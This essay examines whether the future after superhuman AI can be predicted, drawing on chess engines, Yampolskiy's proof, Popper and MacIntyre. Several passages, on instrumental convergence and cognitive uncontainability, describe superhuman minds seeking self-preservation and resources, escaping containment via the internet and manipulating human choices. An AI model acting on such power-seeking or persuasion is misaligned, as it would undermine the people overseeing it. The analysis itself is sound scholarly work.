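Early in the list discussion, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", and he granted that future technology might allow styles of thinking radically different from ours. *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand's summary of a later talk, reports that Vinge again described the far side of the transition as unknowable.

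With that point mostly settled, Hanson turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree we can hardly picture what our descendants might become over a billion years of improving their technology. Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines, mainly because faster processors would speed up progress. Hanson objected that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that a century of faster computers had not sped it up much. Finney answered that computers might have done too little of the world's thinking so far to make a difference. The timing matters for forecasts of human choices because slower change gives people longer to revise their models as they learn.

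Hanson had wanted Vinge himself to develop and defend his claims. On September 11 Yudkowsky replied that Vinge was busy, and that a coherent analysis by a supporter should count too. Five days later Vinge posted his two points again and said that the form of the world after the Singularity was "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson then gave up, writing that he had wrongly assumed Vinge's concept was specific enough to keep a discussion focused, when Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

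The complaint is slightly unfair, because Vinge had named signs that a Singularity was approaching, such as lasting technological unemployment and large software systems that engineers describe in biological terms. But it is mostly right about the period after the Singularity. The strong version of Vinge's claim was definite enough for the critics to find counterexamples. He made the claim more credible by retreating to the mild version, but he never said how to measure understandability or what would count as a difference in kind.

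Nobody in the debate challenged the weakest of the four senses of "unknowable", that people cannot predict exact outcomes, which is also true of ordinary elections. The claim that people cannot make even rough probability judgments failed as a general thesis, because Vinge had only an intuition to set against the counterexamples. It may still hold for social and political institutions, about which Nielsen was unsure, and many human choices depend on those. The claim of incomprehensibility survived only as a comparison, that the new world would be harder to understand than earlier ones but perhaps not beyond human understanding in the way our world is beyond a goldfish's. The claim that people cannot imagine posthuman life from the inside survived best, because Bostrom granted it. He wrote that if posthumans filled the universe with intense bliss, people today still could not know what that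 bliss felt like, although they might predict much of what posthumans did.

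## Chess and the prediction of smarter players

Vinge's argument assumes that only an equal can know what a mind will decide, and the best support for this premise comes from chess. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. A spectator who could name Deep Blue's exact move in any position could play those moves at another board and do as well as the machine. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all of its moves. This includes its programmers, who gave up the ability to foresee its play when they built a machine that played better than they did.

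*Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI theory website Arbital, extends this to every field too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* gives Yudkowsky's wording of the corresponding rule for novelists, which is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Yudkowsky lists some ways for an author to cheat, such as planting a useful object in an early chapter, posing only puzzles that the character can solve, or declaring that a clever-sounding plan works. Forecasters can't use these tricks because they don't control the events they are predicting.

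The restriction to complicated fields matters. Most children learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and after that no opponent, however intelligent, can beat them. Even in chess, a player in check sometimes has only one legal move, which a beginner can predict as well as Kasparov.

The principle also concerns unaided prediction. One reader of the Arbital article objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and get its moves exactly. That is true, but it would take too long, which was also the problem with Sullivan's comparison of people to slow computers. At one position per second, a person would need more than six years to check the roughly 200 million positions that Deep Blue examined each second. Another copy of Deep Blue would be much faster, but neither method helps someone forecast what a mind that nobody has built yet will do.

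### What Yampolskiy proved

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the chess argument into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. The steps are these:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
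4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false, and no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof depends heavily on the word "accurately", which Yampolskiy uses to mean predicting "precisely and consistently" what the system will do, even when one knows its final goals. The supposition has to cover every decision, because foreseeing only some of them doesn't make someone as smart as the system. A beginner can predict Kasparov's move when only one is legal, without playing as well as he does. The proof therefore rules out only a perfect record, and a forecaster who got 999 of every thousand decisions right would not contradict it. The predictions must also come from the forecaster's own thinking, or step 3 fails, because a cheat who hears the computer's moves through an earpiece can make the same decisions without being any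 smarter.

Yampolskiy accepts the main limit of his result, which is that "better-than-random statistical analysis" remains possible. He writes that the result only restricts how accurate such analysis can be. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the forecaster and the system. This rule would be more useful to forecasters than the theorem, but he doesn't derive it. He also cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied processes whose details can be learned only by running them. They found that some are still predictable on a large scale if one ignores the details.

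In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess program Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in positions from ten million human games, producing about 15 billion evaluations. They then trained neural networks to predict these evaluations without searching ahead, and had each network play the move it rated highest. In a tournament among programs, the smallest network reached a rating of 2025 and the largest 2299, while the version of Stockfish they were trained to predict reached 2711. The networks also received less information about earlier moves than Stockfish did, which may account for part of the gap. Still, the result roughly fits a version of Vinge's principle that comes in degrees, since the networks predicted Stockfish well but imperfectly and were strong players, though weaker than Stockfish. It does not support the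 idea that a weaker player can predict nothing about a stronger one's play.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A forecaster who can't predict the moves at all may still be able to predict the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines its title term as being unsure what a smarter agent will do next but confident of the outcome it will reach. A comparison with an imaginary program called RandomBlue shows why this is more than ordinary ignorance.

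White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. A forecaster with no idea which one Deep Blue will choose can give each a probability of 5%. These probabilities are perfectly but trivially calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 moves is played every time. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the forecaster would give to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The forecaster therefore gives any single move the same probability for both programs. If there were 20 legal moves at each of 40 turns, the chance of guessing either program's whole series of moves would be 1 in 20⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10⁵².

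Yet the forecaster expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. These beliefs are consistent because the forecaster can expect Deep Blue to play a good move without knowing which move that is. Suppose exactly one of the 20 moves is best. Deep Blue will very probably play it, while RandomBlue will play it one time in twenty. The forecaster can't tell which move is best, so gives every move a 5% probability for both programs. Someone who could see all the consequences of the rules would know the best move and would assign different probabilities to the two programs' moves.

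The Elo system, which chess players use to compare their strength, puts a number on the forecaster's confidence. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With equal ratings, E is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 100/101, or about 0.99. An expected score is not quite a probability of winning, since 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games or 82 wins and 18 draws. But a forecaster who gives each first move only 5% can reasonably expect a program with an 800-point lead to take 99% of the points.

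In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument with a newer program, Stockfish 17, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain that a surprising move by a stronger player is evidence that the observer missed something about the position. So when Deep Blue plays an odd move, the observer should usually become more confident that it will win, whereas an odd move by RandomBlue is probably just bad.

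Deep Blue itself once moved as RandomBlue would. Near the end of the first game in 1997, which Kasparov won, it dropped the move it had been calculating and played a much worse one. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that a bug had made it play at random. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* also reports that Kasparov mistook it for deep strategy. If so, his inference would have been reasonable about a machine that always played its best move. Vingean uncertainty gives good predictions only when the forecaster correctly judges the other player's competence.

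### From the chessboard to history

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that as AIs that act in the world become smarter, it likewise becomes harder to predict exactly what they will do and easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". Chess makes predicting the outcome look easier than it is, because everybody knows that the players want to win.

Yudkowsky's own example in *Belief in Intelligence* illustrates the problem. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows that the friend wants him to catch his flight and can find the way. If he didn't know whether the friend was taking him to the airport or to lunch, he could predict only that they would reach wherever the friend meant to go. Similarly, a superhuman mind will probably get what it wants,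 but that is compatible with almost any future.

Chess also has a fixed measure of success, because its rules define when a game ends and who has won. Even if everyone knew that a superhuman mind wanted people to be happy, they might not know how it measured happiness or over what period. A mind that counted pleasant hours could arrange very different lives for people, with different choices about work and children, than one that asked them at eighty whether they were satisfied.

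Predicting a win also requires a large difference in skill. Under the Elo formula, nobody can predict the result of a game between equals, however strong they are. If several superhuman minds of similar ability wanted incompatible things, an observer might be sure that one of them would prevail but not know which.

Extra skill helps little in some fields. AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes tasks like tic-tac-toe, which people already do almost perfectly, from tasks like chess, which can be done much better than people do them, and tasks like pinball, which no intelligent being can do well. Parts of history may resemble pinball. If so, knowing a mind's goal and its intelligence wouldn't let anyone predict what will happen in those parts, because the mind couldn't reliably achieve that goal.

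A bad starting position can also cancel a difference in skill. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives DeepMind's program AlphaZero a rating of about 3500 and a grandmaster about 2500. It values a pawn at about 200 rating points and concludes that AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500 and lose reliably to the grandmaster. This is a large extrapolation from one pawn to a queen, and a program trained for such games might do much better. Even so, one has to know what a smarter agent starts with to forecast that it will succeed.

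### Strategies nobody thought of

Outside chess, a smarter agent may also have options that the forecaster has never imagined. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a field if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds or clearly say what it can and can't do. For a beginner, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, because the beginner knows that it won't knock the board over. A mind that could act freely in the world might be uncontainable there too. For example, a perfect tic-tac-toe player can't beat a careful person at the game, but if it got onto the internet, it could pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

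Yudkowsky's strong form of uncontainability involves strategies that people would not recognize as good even if they saw them in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because nobody then knew the facts that make it work. This is a serious problem for detailed forecasts, but a less serious one for forecasts of the result, since the same person could understand "the house will be cooler."

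It is an open question how strange the strategies of superhuman minds would be. The forum post predicts that they would look fairly familiar. It applies physical limits of the kind Nielsen raised in 1998 to engineering: any mind that wants to do much in the world needs a source of energy, has to move that energy to where it is useful, and can't build a heat engine that exceeds the theoretical maximum efficiency. The post also points out that AlphaZero, which learned chess without studying human games, rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and that experts can follow most of its moves. A reader replied that extrapolating from tic-tac-toe to chess to go, and then to still richer fields, suggests that the strategies would look less familiar. Extrapolating seems the better use of the evidence, because the world is much richer than chess. Physical limits are a more reliable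 guide, but they barely constrain what social institutions could look like.

People can also catch up to some extent. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond human knowledge. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. This supports Hanson's view that people can learn new concepts from minds that are ahead of them, though only once such minds exist.

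### When the goal is unknown

A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's final goals may still be able to predict some of its intermediate ones. An agent needs energy, for example, whether it wants to build a cathedral or demolish one. Bostrom gave this idea, called instrumental convergence, its best-known form in 2012. He argued that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual examples are staying in existence, gaining information and acquiring resources.

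Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, worked out how much can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown. He represents this ignorance by drawing the agent's goals at random, so that every outcome is equally likely to be its favorite, every set of goals is possible, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. He treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including gambles between outcomes. He proves that if one position offers everything another offers and something more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first.

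Suppose one door leads only to outcome x, and another leads to a free choice among n outcomes, including x. If we ignore ties, each of the n outcomes has a 1/n chance of being the agent's favorite. The agent takes the second door unless its favorite is x, in which case both doors are equally good and it may as well toss a coin. So it takes the second door with probability 1 − 1/(2n), which is 75% when n is 2 and 95% when n is 10. The forecast improves as the difference in power grows. Tarsney similarly concludes that convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

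Survival fits this pattern, with some idealization, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore it. Most real choices don't fit, because each option closes off something that another leaves open. For example, a mind might have to choose between more computers now and better relations with its neighbors later, and these may not be comparable in power. Tarsney proves that no convergent aim can rank every pair of options, and he thinks the idea of convergent aims may have "limited predictive utility" for this reason.

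Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a different part of the argument, the inference that most agents will pursue whatever is useful for most goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This is a good objection for agents with several goals, such as people. Tarsney's result still holds in one sense, since a random goal can include a dislike of robbery. But then robbery no longer offers everything honesty offers and more, so the theorem doesn't apply.

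It may also be wrong to treat the goals as random, because whoever builds or enlarges these minds will presumably try to give them some goals rather than others. In 1998 Bostrom suggested listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when superintelligence arrives, and working out what sort of world each would lead to. This gives more detailed conditional forecasts than instrumental convergence can, but it requires predicting what people will value by then, which is a large part of the original question.

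Instrumental convergence supports some forecasts, such as that many superhuman minds would collect energy and protect themselves. It is of very little direct use in predicting whether people will still marry, though it would matter to them indirectly if the minds wanted the land people live on.

### How ordinary people become harder to predict

Vinge's principle does not apply directly to people with unaltered brains, who are no smarter than the forecaster. Their chess moves are fairly easy to predict. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that the program Allie predicts about 56% of human moves exactly, and that its accuracy rises as the game goes on.

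Stronger chess players may be better at predicting people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes a test of 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to looking ahead a certain number of moves. The stronger versions predicted the moves of human players more accurately at almost every level, including fairly weak ones. So a superhuman mind might find human choices quite predictable even if people could not predict what it would do.

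But Allie is given the position before it makes each prediction. Knowing Kasparov's habits would have been of limited use to someone trying to predict his twentieth move against Deep Blue before the game began, because the position by then would depend on Deep Blue's earlier moves. The same is true of predicting ordinary people who live alongside smarter minds. A forecaster might predict very well which of two jobs a forty-year-old nurse would choose if offered both, and still not know whether there will be any jobs for nurses, or what else she could do with her time.

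People's choices also depend on what they believe about the smarter minds. In the second game in 1997, Kasparov set a kind of trap that computers usually fell for, and Deep Blue avoided it with a very strong move. Deep Blue later made a mistake that would have let him draw, but he resigned instead. His aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov had assumed a computer would never allow the draw, and that he would have looked for it against a human. Campbell suspected that the random move in the first game had led Kasparov to overestimate the machine. Kasparov, speaking through Greengard, called that ridiculous. Either way, someone who knew only how well Kasparov played would have expected him to find the draw.

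A smarter mind could also try to change what people choose. Yampolskiy quotes an argument for expecting strong uncontainability in human psychology, because the field is complicated, much of it is unknown, and the ways people have found so far to exploit it were often surprising. This is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that undiscovered methods of persuasion are much more powerful than the known ones. Even if they are, human choices might not become harder to predict. Suppose everyone knew that a superhuman persuader wanted a certain candidate to win an election. Nobody could say which arguments it would use or which voters it would approach first, but a forecaster might be more confident of the result than in any ordinary election. If nobody knew which candidate it favored, even extensive knowledge of voters might be little help.

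## The invention of the wheel and the growth of knowledge

Unlike the argument from chess, an older argument doesn't depend on anyone being smarter than the forecaster. If it is right, people can't predict the history of even their own human society. The philosopher Karl Popper used it against what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists can find laws or trends in past events and use them to predict the course of history. One of his main examples was Marx's theory that capitalism must break down and give way to socialism.

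### Popper's five steps

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper wrote that he had refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons". His argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
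4. So there can be no theory of history that yields predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and a limited food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. McDonough thinks Marx had a further problem, because Marx's own books added to human knowledge. Capitalists could read in them how capitalism was likely to fail and change their practices to prevent it. Influential people who read any other forecast could likewise act to prevent what it predicts.

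Popper ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. He accepted conditional forecasts, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. By his argument, whether people will still marry in 2100 is unpredictable to the extent that it depends on future discoveries. It may depend on them a lot or a little.

### Predicting one's own results

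Popper thought the second step was convincing by itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest gives the example that if somebody in 1957 had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He gave one in *The Open Universe* (1982), crediting the technique to the mathematician Alan Turing. He concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A much simpler example illustrates the idea. Suppose a machine must announce on Monday whether it will print "yes" or "no" on Tuesday, and its program makes it print the opposite of whatever it announced. Its announcement will be wrong however powerful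 the machine is. A second machine could watch the first and predict its answer correctly, as long as it didn't interfere. But a society contains its own forecasters. Popper therefore concluded, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. The same limit would apply to a society of superhuman minds.

The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed Popper's *The Open Universe* in the *London Review of Books*. He found it reasonable to say that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". So, like Yampolskiy's proof about superintelligence, Popper's proof rules out only perfect prediction. Scientists can't know the result of next year's experiment, but they may have good grounds for giving it a 70% chance of success.

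Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects instead that Popper gets his second step from a definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any such knowledge. Similarly, a professor who tells a class that they can't know the answers they don't know hasn't shown that the exam contains questions they can't answer.

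The objection is right about the logic but changes less than it seems to, because the article accepts that history is full of discoveries nobody anticipated and that more are likely. It does make Popper's argument an empirical one, which depends on how often discoveries have upset forecasts of a given sort. Logic alone can't settle that. The article also points out that someone who can't know the whole course of history may still know some things about it. Popper's third step is plausible if "the course of history" means all the important developments, but much less plausible if it means any of them.

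### The wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the second step with an example he credited to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then stops, aghast to realize that describing the wheel amounts to inventing it, so nobody will invent it later.

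MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, since stating the prediction requires having the concept. He wrote "radically" to exclude concepts like the flying machine, which people described long before anyone built one. Anybody who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas. He also distinguished rational prediction from mere foretelling. Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess, may have foretold airplanes in the sixteenth century, but she had no grounds for it.

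The wheel may not pass this defense's test either. Someone who had moved a heavy stone on rolling logs and dragged a sledge could have thought of something like a cart by combining the two. Many inventions look like combinations once they exist, and MacIntyre gave no way to tell beforehand which future ones will be more than that. His argument is valid for radically new concepts, but it doesn't show how much of the future depends on them.

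The argument also applies only to forecasters who lack the concept. A visitor from a society with wheels could watch the Stone Age people rolling logs and predict, without contradiction, that one of them would soon think of a wheel. Similarly, a superhuman mind might foresee human discoveries, though not its own.

MacIntyre applied the argument beyond technology, to the invention of tragedy at Athens and to Luther's doctrine that faith alone justifies a sinner. Luther's teaching changed what many people thought God required of them. If MacIntyre is right, some changes in values, like the invention of the wheel, are unpredictable because a forecaster who could state the new moral idea would already have had it. But having an idea is different from getting millions of people to accept it. When a minority already holds a moral view, a forecaster needs no new concept to predict that it will spread.

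MacIntyre also argued from mathematics. Alonzo Church had proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a rich enough system, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no program could identify unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove within ten years. This doesn't follow, because he asked the program to identify only some of these formulas, and Church's result doesn't rule that out. A program could search for short proofs, find a few, and predict that mathematicians will soon find them too. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from estimating the odds that a well-known conjecture will be proved.

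### Forecasting without the invention

People can often predict that somebody will solve a problem without knowing the solution. MacIntyre conceded this when he listed, as one of the regularities of social life, that assigning more qualified scientists to a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. A defender of Popper can correctly answer that this predicts only that the knowledge will exist, not what it will be, but for many purposes that is enough. Someone deciding whether to train for a job that machines may soon do needs to know whether they will do it much more than how.

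A forecaster can also work from an invention's function. The Stone Age speaker could have said, "Within ten years somebody will find a way for two people to move a load that now takes ten." This doesn't describe a rim or spokes, but it supports predictions about human choices. People would probably build with heavier stones, carry more goods to their neighbors and disagree about who should keep the tracks clear. The Mises Wire article mentions that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set.

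Forecasts from function cover only the functions that somebody has thought of. A person who wanted to move stones would not have foreseen that wheels would also shape pots, grind grain and keep time in clocks. Such forecasts are therefore likely to be most reliable where people already want something badly and lack the means to get it, and least reliable where an invention creates a new want or changes what people consider acceptable to want.

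### Decisions, games and accidents

MacIntyre named three sources of unpredictability besides new concepts: decisions that people have yet to make, the game-like character of social life, and accident.

While a woman is still making up her mind, she can't predict what she will choose. A friend who knows her well might predict it, but he can't predict the decisions he has yet to make himself, so he can't predict how they will affect her choices or the options open to her. MacIntyre inferred that nobody can fully predict anybody else. He considered a chess player who knows that his identical twin always makes the same endgame moves as he does, and who hears that the twin faced the same position yesterday. The player can predict that he will make "the same move as my brother", but he still can't say whether he will move the knight or the bishop, which is what he has to decide.

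A forecaster's indecision about her own acts makes other people's choices harder to predict only if her acts affect those choices. A demographer in Paris has no noticeable effect on whether a particular couple in Kansas marries, so her indecision about her own life doesn't make their decision harder to predict. The difficulty would be more serious for a superhuman mind with great power over people. It might know human psychology extremely well, but if people's options depended on what it did next, it couldn't predict their choices until it had decided what to do.

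Social life resembles a game because people try to predict one another while hiding their own intentions. MacIntyre added that people usually play several games at once. In a labor contract negotiation, a union leader may also want a job with the employer, and the government's representative may plan to run for office in a district full of union voters. Often nobody can list the players and pieces in advance. In a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg, a moderately good player can win as the Confederates, although General Lee lost. The player knows from the start which units will take part, where they will fight and for how long, while Lee did not know he was about to fight the battle.

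The Tet offensive of 1968 exposed this problem in a computer simulation of the Vietnam War by badly upsetting its predictions. Jeffrey Milstein and William Mitchell had built the simulation partly on an earlier analysis of the Anglo-German naval race. They proposed to include the factors behind Tet in future studies. MacIntyre thought they had missed the point, since the next surprise would come from some other factor they had not included.

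However, some regularities remain even when people conceal what they will choose. Two skilled players of rock-paper-scissors try to be as unpredictable as possible, so each plays rock about a third of the time.

MacIntyre's examples of accident include the molehill that killed William III and the cold that led Napoleon to delegate command at Waterloo. No general can allow for every such accident in a battle plan.

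MacIntyre did not claim that prediction is logically impossible in these three cases, or that human behavior lacks causes. *After Virtue* imagines computers that make decisions, compete and exchange information. An engineer could explain every movement in them electronically, yet the computers could not predict their own inventions or the decisions they had not yet made, and a power failure might surprise them. *Comments on MacIntyre* (2013), a response to his later paper on the "messiness" of social science, remarks that nothing in his account there suggests that social phenomena are indeterminate, and asks what else could explain the messiness. One answer, suggested by the computer example, is that forecasters are usually part of what they are trying to forecast, which greater intelligence would not change.

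### Regularities and their limits

MacIntyre thought that much of social life is predictable all the same. People keep to schedules and are good at guessing what others expect of them. By his account, the economist Thomas Schelling asked a hundred people when and where they would go to meet a stranger in Manhattan who had only the same information, and more than eighty chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. There are also statistical regularities. People catch more colds in winter, and the best guide to how a man in Britain will vote is how his best friend votes. Snowstorms, malnutrition and plague constrain everyone in fairly regular ways. Society also has some causal regularities of its own. In nineteenth- and twentieth-century Britain and Germany, a child's social class largely determined their chances of an education.

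Some regularities in human life would probably survive a Singularity better than others. People with unaltered bodies would still suffer from malnutrition if they had too little to eat. Statistical regularities are less secure because, as MacIntyre noted, people often know them without knowing their causes. Someone who doesn't know why friends vote alike can't say whether they would still do so if each took political advice from a machine.

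He compares social science with physics. Physicists know that the simple gas laws fail at very low temperatures and very high pressures, so they know when to stop relying on them. Social scientists rarely know the limits of their own rules. James Davies proposed in 1962 that revolutions happen when a setback sharply disappoints expectations that have been rising for some time. The historian Walter Laqueur cited the Russian and Chinese revolutions as counterexamples, and nobody could state when the rule holds. A forecaster facing very rapid change has many rules like this and can be fairly sure that some will fail, but doesn't know which.

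Crude regularities can still predict better than sophisticated theory. MacIntyre cited a 1975 study by Smyth and Ash, which found that the OECD's economic forecasts since 1967 had been less successful than naive methods, such as assuming that growth would match its average over the previous ten years. He used this to embarrass economists, but the naive methods that did better were also ways of forecasting.

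A dispute over longtermism also concerned how much forecasters can predict from regularities. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, used Popper's argument against longtermists who forecast superintelligence. Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had objected that, in Popper's sense, nobody can predict the social and technological developments that matter for climate change either. People still plan for climate change with conditional forecasts, and Daniel thought they could do the same for AI, which he saw as harder to forecast but not a different kind of problem.

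Masrani replied that climate forecasts depend on physical laws, which always hold, whereas forecasts of AI depend on trends such as Moore's law, and trends stop. For example, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not be fifty feet tall at age fifty. Popper had drawn the same distinction. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, and he saw no reason to expect that anyone could predict revolutions the same way. *Revisiting Popper* (2009) criticizes his reading of Marx but agrees that sociology and economics offer no general theories for predicting large historical change.

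Masrani is right that a trend alone can't support an unconditional forecast. But the climate in 2100 also depends on how much fuel people burn, which no physical law fixes, so the contrast between the two subjects is less sharp than Masrani suggests. A trend that might stop can still support a judgment about how likely it is to stop. For example, people can predict children's heights quite well because they have seen other children grow up. Forecasters of the Singularity have no such comparison, since nobody has watched another society acquire superhuman minds.

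### Faster innovation

Popper's argument applied as much in 1957 as in any later year, so it can't explain why the future should become unknowable at a particular point. An explanation would have to involve something that changes over time, and the obvious candidate is the rate at which new knowledge arrives.

A simple model, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how much this adds. Suppose that innovations capable of breaking a certain forecast arrive at random, independently of one another, and on average every m years. The probability that none arrives in the next t years is

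P = e^(−t/m).

| Average gap between innovations | Chance that a ten-year forecast escapes | Length of forecast with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.61 | 13.9 years |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 3.5 years |
| 1 year | 0.00005 | 8 months |

If innovations come four times as often, the prediction horizon is a quarter as far away. The chance of escape falls smoothly as the forecast gets longer, with no sudden cutoff. Even in the last row, a forecast for the coming month has a 0.92 probability of escaping.

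For there to be a date past which no forecast survives, the rate of innovation would have to become infinite at that date. Suppose the date is T years from now, and that after s years innovations arrive at a rate of 1/(T − s) per year. The chance that a forecast survives for t years is then (T − t)/T, which reaches zero when t equals T. If T is 20 years, a ten-year forecast has an even chance of surviving, a nineteen-year forecast has a chance of 0.05, and no forecast lasts the full twenty. But this requires infinitely many innovations in twenty years, which physical limits would presumably prevent, as they would for endlessly doubling machines.

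The model leaves out the fact that one invention often makes others possible, so real innovations probably come in clusters. The average gap between innovations that matter to a forecast also differs from one forecast to another. The wheel would ruin a prediction of how far traders can carry their goods, but not a prediction that they will sleep at night. Rapid progress could therefore make the horizon very short for questions about work while leaving it long for questions about friendship or grief, at least among people whose brains stay as they are.

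### Pinball and the limits of any forecaster

In chaotic systems, such as Hamacher's economic model, unpredictability comes from growing measurement errors rather than from new ideas. AI Impacts counts pinball among the tasks that no intelligent being can do well. It worked out why for an idealized machine in which a ball bounces without friction among three round disks.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk of radius R a small distance d to one side of the path the forecaster assumed. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits it at an angle at least d/R away from the expected one, and the rebound doubles this error. After crossing the gap L to the next disk, the ball is off course by at least 2Ld/R. With disks 2 centimeters in radius and 5 centimeters apart, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5.

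Each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by five, so an error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ meters, grows to 2.4 centimeters in twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Measuring the starting position ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by less than one and a half bounces. Quantum mechanics also limits the forecast at this scale, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. AI Impacts acknowledges that a superintelligence might predict better than people do after eight bounces, but it would soon meet the same limit.

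Popper had used the same idea in *The Open Universe*. According to Maynard Smith's review, the book cites a result by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard to show that a vanishingly small difference at the start can produce an indefinitely large one at the end. This limit differs from the one in the story of the wheel, because the pinball forecaster knows every place the ball could go and lacks only precision, whereas the Stone Age forecaster lacked the idea of a wheel. A cleverer person might have thought of the wheel, but would still need more precise information to predict the ball's path.

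Chaos affects some questions about human choices more than others. A missed bus may determine whether two people ever meet, but the number of weddings in their city next year doesn't depend on it. Even in pinball, anyone can predict that the ball will eventually escape from the three disks.

Professional pinball players deal with chaos mostly by avoiding it. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. Superhuman minds that wanted reliable results might similarly keep society out of situations where small accidents have large effects. MacIntyre observed that people already try to make their surroundings predictable so that their plans can succeed. If far more capable minds did this thoroughly, human life might become more predictable, at least to them and perhaps to anyone who knew their goals.

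## The contraceptive pill and changing values

MacIntyre argued that nobody could have predicted Luther's doctrine, because anyone able to state it would already have had the idea. But many changes in values begin when a technology makes an old idea easier to live by. The contraceptive pill is a good test of whether people can foresee such changes. Well-known authors wrote about birth control and morals decades before the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first pill in 1960, and economists have since tried to measure its effects.

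### What Haldane and Russell expected

In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane (1924) counted the control of conception among about six "biological inventions" in human history, along with the domestication of animals and the brewing of alcohol. He thought every such invention seems indecent to people who are unfamiliar with it. His example was milk, which people drink although a cow produces it for her calf and the thought of drinking her other secretions disgusts them. Milking now seems natural and has its own customs. Haldane concluded that a biological invention tends to "begin as a perversion and end as a ritual". One can make this forecast about moral opinion without knowing how the invention works.

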